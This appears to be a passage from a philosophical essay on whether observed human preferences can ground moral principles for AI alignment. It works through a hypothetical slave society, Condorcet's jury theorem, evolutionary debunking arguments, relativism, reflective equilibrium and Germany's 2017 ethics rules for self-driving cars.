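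Preferences can also adapt to oppression, an objection that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes from Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Someone with no hope of freedom may gradually come to want it less. If the preference for freedom fell from 30 to 10, the total would switch to favoring slavery because slavery had crushed people's hopes. Harsanyi's proposal to count the preferences people would have if they were well informed helps when they don't know what they are missing. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that adapted preferences aren't any better informed than the earlier ones, so the amount of information doesn't determine which to follow.

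### "People are reliable judges of right and wrong"

If moral truths exist and people are fairly good at recognizing them, widespread agreement on a moral claim is evidence for it. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows how strong that evidence could be. If each person answers a yes-or-no question independently and has the same chance, above 50%, of being right, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows. When each person has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%.

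But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 2% of the time. So before using the theorem, we need a reason to think people do better than chance on the question.

We also need their errors to be independent. If each adult in the slave society independently had a 60% chance of being right, their 95 to 5 split would favor the view that slavery is permissible by about 7 quadrillion to 1. That figure is absurd because the free people learned their views from the same laws, sermons and relatives, and they all profit from slavery.

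A shared bias limits how reliable a majority can be, however large the group. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something in everyone's upbringing leads them all to the wrong answer, and that otherwise each person independently has a 90% chance of being right. Each person is then right 63% of the time, which is better than chance. But a majority of a million people is right only 70% of the time, because in the other 30% of cases they all make the same mistake.

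A defender of the premise can respond by giving more weight to agreement among people who are unlikely to share a bias. People with very different religions, incomes and interests agree that it's wrong to torture someone for fun, and that agreement seems to count for more than the slaveholders' agreement about slavery. This is an improvement, but it requires a way to tell who is reliable. Kim and colleagues raise this problem for GenEth, a program that learns ethical principles from the judgments of professional ethicists. We can't check whether ethicists usually get the right answer unless we have another way to find that answer.

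Even if people's judgments are reliable, their choices may not be, since people sometimes do what they believe is wrong.

### Did evolution bias everyone?

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss a bias that all humans might share. They adapt a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia. But you no longer have a good reason to hold the belief, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

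Evolutionary debunking arguments are based on where our values came from. Our ancestors' values helped them survive and raise children, and we inherited many of the tendencies behind those values. If natural selection favored these tendencies for reasons unconnected to moral truth, the fact that nearly everyone shares the resulting values is poor evidence that they are correct. Surveying more people wouldn't help, since they all have the same evolutionary history.

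Debunking arguments can be global, targeting all our moral values, or local, targeting only some. A global argument would undermine consequentialism along with its rivals, but several philosophers have used local arguments in ways that favor consequentialism. Joshua Greene argues that deontological values are less justified than consequentialist ones. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary debunking undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone, which natural selection is unlikely to have favored directly.

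If a modeler accepts Greene's argument and discards people's reluctance to push a man off a footbridge, consequentialism will probably fit the remaining judgments well. But the main support for consequentialism would then come from the argument for discarding the data, and someone with a different view of our evolutionary history could discard other judgments and get another theory. Our concern for other people's welfare probably has evolutionary roots too, in caring for children and allies. A consequentialist who thinks reasoning can legitimately extend that concern to strangers has to explain why reasoning couldn't also turn an inherited reluctance to attack people into a justified constraint.

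Dale and Saad call the status of debunking arguments extremely controversial. Some critics reject them because they seem to undermine too many of our other beliefs. Still, local debunking arguments can be useful against particular views. Dale and Saad suggest that a procedure for combining preferences might exclude those thoroughly shaped by discredited beliefs about in-groups and out-groups. In the slave society, that could exclude most of the free people's views about slavery, in which case the better-supported conclusion would fit the data less well.

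### "Human attitudes determine what is right"

Burping after dinner is rude in some places because people there regard it as rude, and there is no further fact about etiquette that they could all have missed. If morality works the same way, then facts about people's attitudes determine what is right, as well as providing evidence of it.

Relativism is the simplest version of this view. In one common form, it holds that an act is right in a society if the society's moral code permits it. Relativists can explain why moral codes vary so much without supposing that most societies are mistaken about morality. But if a fitted theory accurately described the slave society's code, relativism would make that theory correct for that society. An abolitionist there would be wrong by definition, and would become right only after persuading enough people. The abolitionist might also belong to a church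 that condemns slavery, and relativists would need to explain which group's code applies.

Other naturalists, who think moral facts are a kind of natural fact, identify what is right with what people would approve of under better conditions. Dale and Saad describe a simple version in which moral facts are whatever moral views people would settle on if they had full information and reflected in a specified way. On this view, the slaveholders can all be wrong. Many of them might stop accepting slavery if they vividly understood what it was like to be enslaved.

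This view avoids the worst result of relativism, but it reduces observed choices to a starting point for reflection. A theory that fits them is correct only if reflection wouldn't change them in ways that matter. The naturalist also has to choose the ideal conditions for reflection. If they require only information and consistency, a callous slaveholder might meet them and still approve of slavery. If they also require impartial concern for everyone, anyone who meets them will almost certainly reject slavery, but the naturalist has then made a moral requirement one of the conditions.

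Such views don't refute Hume. A naturalist might say that being right just is being what people would approve of after reflection, as water just is H₂O. But "this is H₂O" doesn't logically imply "this is water" unless we add that water is H₂O. Similarly, "people would approve of this after reflection" doesn't logically imply "this is right" unless we add the naturalist's claim about what rightness is as a bridge premise, and that claim would need its own support.

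Evolutionary arguments can also challenge moral beliefs if attitudes determine the moral truth. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose the required process of reflection would lead people to drop this belief once they learned certain facts about human evolution. Evidence for those facts would then be evidence that the belief is false.

### "It is legitimate to act on people's preferences"

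This premise leads to a different conclusion, that institutions may act on T whether or not it is correct, as a kidney exchange might follow a rule that people had fairly voted for. Gabriel defends a similar approach to AI. He argues that the main challenge is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify true moral principles. If the aim were to identify true principles, designers confident in their own moral theory could impose it on everyone else.

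But acting on a popular preference isn't always legitimate. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a system can reflect majority values while seriously burdening minorities, and concludes that preferences are evidence for alignment but not its final standard. In the slave society, an extreme example, a rule that the five enslaved people could reasonably reject isn't legitimate just because the other 95 like it. If a legitimate rule must be one that everyone affected could endorse, that requirement rules out slavery, whichever theory fits the free people's choices.

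Data on people's choices also aren't a record of consent. Playing a driving game on a website doesn't authorize a company to program real cars based on the player's choices.

### "Nobody ought to do what they can't do"

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". On this view, if you can't swim and have no other way to reach a drowning child, it isn't true that you ought to rescue the child. Behavior can help show what people are able to do, so it can count against a theory that demands more than that.

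For example, if the simulator drivers who hit five pedestrians couldn't have reached the empty lane in time, it isn't true that they ought to have steered into it. But this excuses them under both utilitarian and Kantian theories. The principle can only remove requirements, so it gives no reason to choose between theories that demand only what people can do.

A modeler can also easily mistake unwillingness for inability. If nobody in the slave society has ever freed a slave, a modeler might give "free your slaves" a probability close to zero, even though any slaveholder could do it by signing a document. If a strong enough desire to keep one's property counted as inability, the greediest people would have the fewest duties.

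People's unwillingness to accept a principle can still matter when choosing a policy. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics* (2022), note that if the public would completely reject a well-supported ethical approach, adopting it might be infeasible or have bad side effects. For example, a regulator who thinks self-driving cars should always minimize deaths might permit cars that protect their passengers first, because otherwise people would keep driving more dangerous cars themselves. That would be a sensible compromise, but it wouldn't show that protecting passengers first was the better principle.

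### Does Hume's point apply to AI that learns from behavior?

Companies that train chatbots on people's preferences rarely state a premise connecting those preferences to what people ought to do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preferences in place of values to the economic theory of revealed preference. If that theory's assumptions were correct, training on enough preferences should align a system with human values.

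*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that facts about what people choose can't show what they ought to do, partly because of Hume's argument that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is" alone. The same recorded choice might express a deep moral commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or a wish to influence the AI. On Spizzirri's view, more behavioral data can't resolve this ambiguity, because the ambiguity is between what people chose and what they ought to choose.

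Spizzirri is right that behavioral data don't imply norms, but this example doesn't show it. Commitments and whims are both facts about a person's mind, so telling them apart is a descriptive task. A researcher could ask again a month later to detect whims, ask in private to reduce conformity, and explain the options to clear up misunderstandings. Interpreting the answers would require assumptions about how people make mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, but not knowledge of what is right. Hume's gap would remain even if every test worked perfectly. A researcher could establish that a slaveholder had a deep, well-informed commitment to slavery without learning whether slavery was permissible.

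Spizzirri also describes the assumption that people have a utility function as a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice. This confuses the descriptive claim that a driver acts as if maximizing a utility function with the normative claim that the car ought to maximize the same function. Someone could make the descriptive claim just to predict traffic.

Spizzirri considers the objection that behavior might track objective moral facts, and replies that we wouldn't know when a system had found those facts rather than the biases of its sample. This is a serious difficulty, but Spizzirri concedes that if behavior did track moral facts, alignment would be a problem of estimation. Data can help with an estimate even when they don't logically settle the answer. How much they help depends on whether people are reliable judges and whether their errors are independent, and Hume's point doesn't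 address either question.

The paper proposes an "open specification". Designers would build an AI system that keeps revising its values, and the concepts it uses to understand them, through contact with people's moral reasoning, instead of training it toward a fixed target. Spizzirri accepts that this wouldn't solve the is-ought problem either, so that problem is no reason to prefer it. In the slave society, a system in constant contact with local moral debate could become very good at defending slavery. Revising a system's values may still be wise for other reasons, such as unforeseen changes in the world.

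Dale and Saad also worry that even if inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) gave a system exactly the values its designers wanted, the system might abandon those values after encountering a debunking argument about where they came from. The designers could try to use human examples to teach it to respond well to such arguments, but experts disagree about what a good response would be.

### Principles that need facts

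Kim and colleagues use ethical principles to specify conditions that an act has to meet, and observation to help determine whether the act meets them. They therefore avoid deriving the principles from behavior.

One ethical principle requires that your reasons for an act could still apply if everyone with those reasons did the same. Suppose you steal a watch from a shop because you want it and can get away with it. If everyone stole for those reasons, shops would improve their security and you could no longer get away with it, so the theft violates the principle. To check whether shops would do this, researchers could ask shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft, without needing to ask whether anyone approves of stealing.

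The same principle applies to an ambulance driver who uses the siren even on routine trips to arrive sooner. If all ambulance drivers did this and other drivers started ignoring sirens, the siren would no longer save time. A survey of other drivers could show whether they would ignore it. Popular opinion about driving can also matter directly. Pulling out without waiting for a gap may be fairly safe where other drivers expect it, but could cause a crash where they don't. A principle that tells drivers to maximize expected well-being can therefore have different implications in the two places.

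This approach gives a much better answer about slavery. Kim and colleagues also have a principle of respect for autonomy, which forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. The relevant facts are what the five enslaved people are trying to do and whether slavery stops them, not whether the other 95 people approve.

The approach is only as good as its principles. Kim and colleagues derive theirs from the idea that a reason justifying an act for one person must justify it for anyone in the same position. People who accept that idea can still disagree about what follows from it. A thief's reasons might be very specific, such as wanting a watch from a shop whose only camera broke that morning. So few thieves would share them that shops might not respond, and the theft could pass the first test. Another principle might still forbid it, but behavioral data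 wouldn't show which principles to include.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with norms suited to an AI system's social role. They accept learning a reward function for a narrow job, such as buying groceries, where people will usually trade quality against cost. But someone who rates how well a chatbot followed instructions is judging it as an assistant rather than saying what would be best overall. A system with a wider role should therefore follow the standards of a good assistant, even when its user would prefer something else.

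Li applies this idea to hospitals. Nurses may learn to emphasize holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus on diagnosis and treatment. Pooling everyone's preferences would hide these differences and the principles both professions share, such as respect for patients' autonomy.

However, roles can be unjust. The slave society might have detailed standards for a good overseer, and an AI system that met them all would be a very effective oppressor. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on the standards, and the enslaved people would presumably refuse. But this answer depends on counting enslaved people as stakeholders and requiring their agreement. Those are moral commitments that observing how overseers behave wouldn't reveal.

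### Reflective equilibrium with survey data

Reflective equilibrium is not an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Someone who uses it to think about slavery might start from the normative claim that slavery is wrong, not from the psychological fact that they believe it is wrong.

Awad, who also led the Moral Machine experiment, and colleagues propose a version of reflective equilibrium that uses survey data. Researchers write moral principles as code, logic or mathematical formulas. They also measure the moral judgments of representative samples of experts and the public, then compare the principles with the judgments on test cases. When the two conflict, either can be revised, as in ordinary reflective equilibrium.

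For example, an algorithm for allocating kidneys might give priority to patients in better general health. This principle could seem reasonable until tests show that it disadvantages poor patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses. The researchers could then change the principle and test it again.

Awad and colleagues suggest other limited uses for data on public opinion, such as breaking a tie when ethical theories conflict. Researchers could also estimate what people would want if they were better informed and less biased. In the kidney case, they would adjust the weights fitted to people's choices, using evidence about what unbiased participants would choose. Sometimes informing people may be better than adjusting their answers. Most people don't know how painful and inconvenient dialysis is, and learning about it could change their views.

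These proposals are sensible because they let researchers use survey results to raise questions without treating them as the final answer. But since the inputs are facts about what people think, researchers must still decide which opinions to accept as moral premises. In the slave society, they might find that "treat people as equals" conflicts with nearly everyone's acceptance of slavery. They could resolve the conflict by rejecting slavery or by restricting the principle to free people. Correcting false beliefs about the enslaved people would help, but consistency alone wouldn't determine which option to choose.

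### A popular preference that Germany rejected

In June 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, a report containing 20 rules for self-driving cars. The commission's 14 members included a former constitutional judge, a bishop, academics and managers from two carmakers. *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (Luetge, 2017) describes the code as one of the first broad ethics codes for such cars to precede regulation.

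The ninth rule forbids cars from distinguishing between potential crash victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. This conflicts with Moral Machine visitors' preferences for sparing the young, women and athletes. Awad and colleagues cite the conflict over age as an example of disagreement between policymakers and the public.

The commission couldn't have considered the Moral Machine results, which came out in 2018. But it knew of research on public opinion about crashes, since its bibliography includes the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues about sacrificing passengers. It based the rule on principle, not popularity. In 2021, when the Moral Machine results were well known, Germany's parliament included a similar ban on weighing lives by personal features in its law on self-driving cars.

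The commission's reasoning follows a 2006 judgment by Germany's constitutional court, which held that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane carrying innocent passengers because sacrificing them to save others would treat them as mere instruments. The commission similarly refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

Yet it accepted that a general policy of programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It compared this to vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk even though it harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Suppose a future crash involves four people, one in one lane and three in the other, and you are equally likely to be any of them. Your chance of being hit is one in two if the car chooses a lane by tossing a coin, but one in four if it always hits the smaller group. You therefore have a reason to accept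 the policy of hitting the smaller group, even though it might kill you.

This argument works only if the policy lowers everyone's risk equally, as the commission requires. Cyclists who usually ride alone might benefit less than people who walk in groups. The commission also couldn't agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can't save them all. It leaned toward minimizing deaths in those cases but called for more study.

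The same argument seems to count against favoring the young, since that would raise the risk for people who are already old. A defender of the popular preference could reply that everyone is young before they are old, so a rule that favored the young might give people who lived their whole lives under it a better chance of reaching old age. That is a serious argument for weighing age, though it wouldn't justify favoring women or athletes. Its main weakness is that people who are already old when the rule takes effect would face the added risk without having been protected when they were young. Whether that is fair to them doesn't depend on how many website visitors preferred to spare the young.
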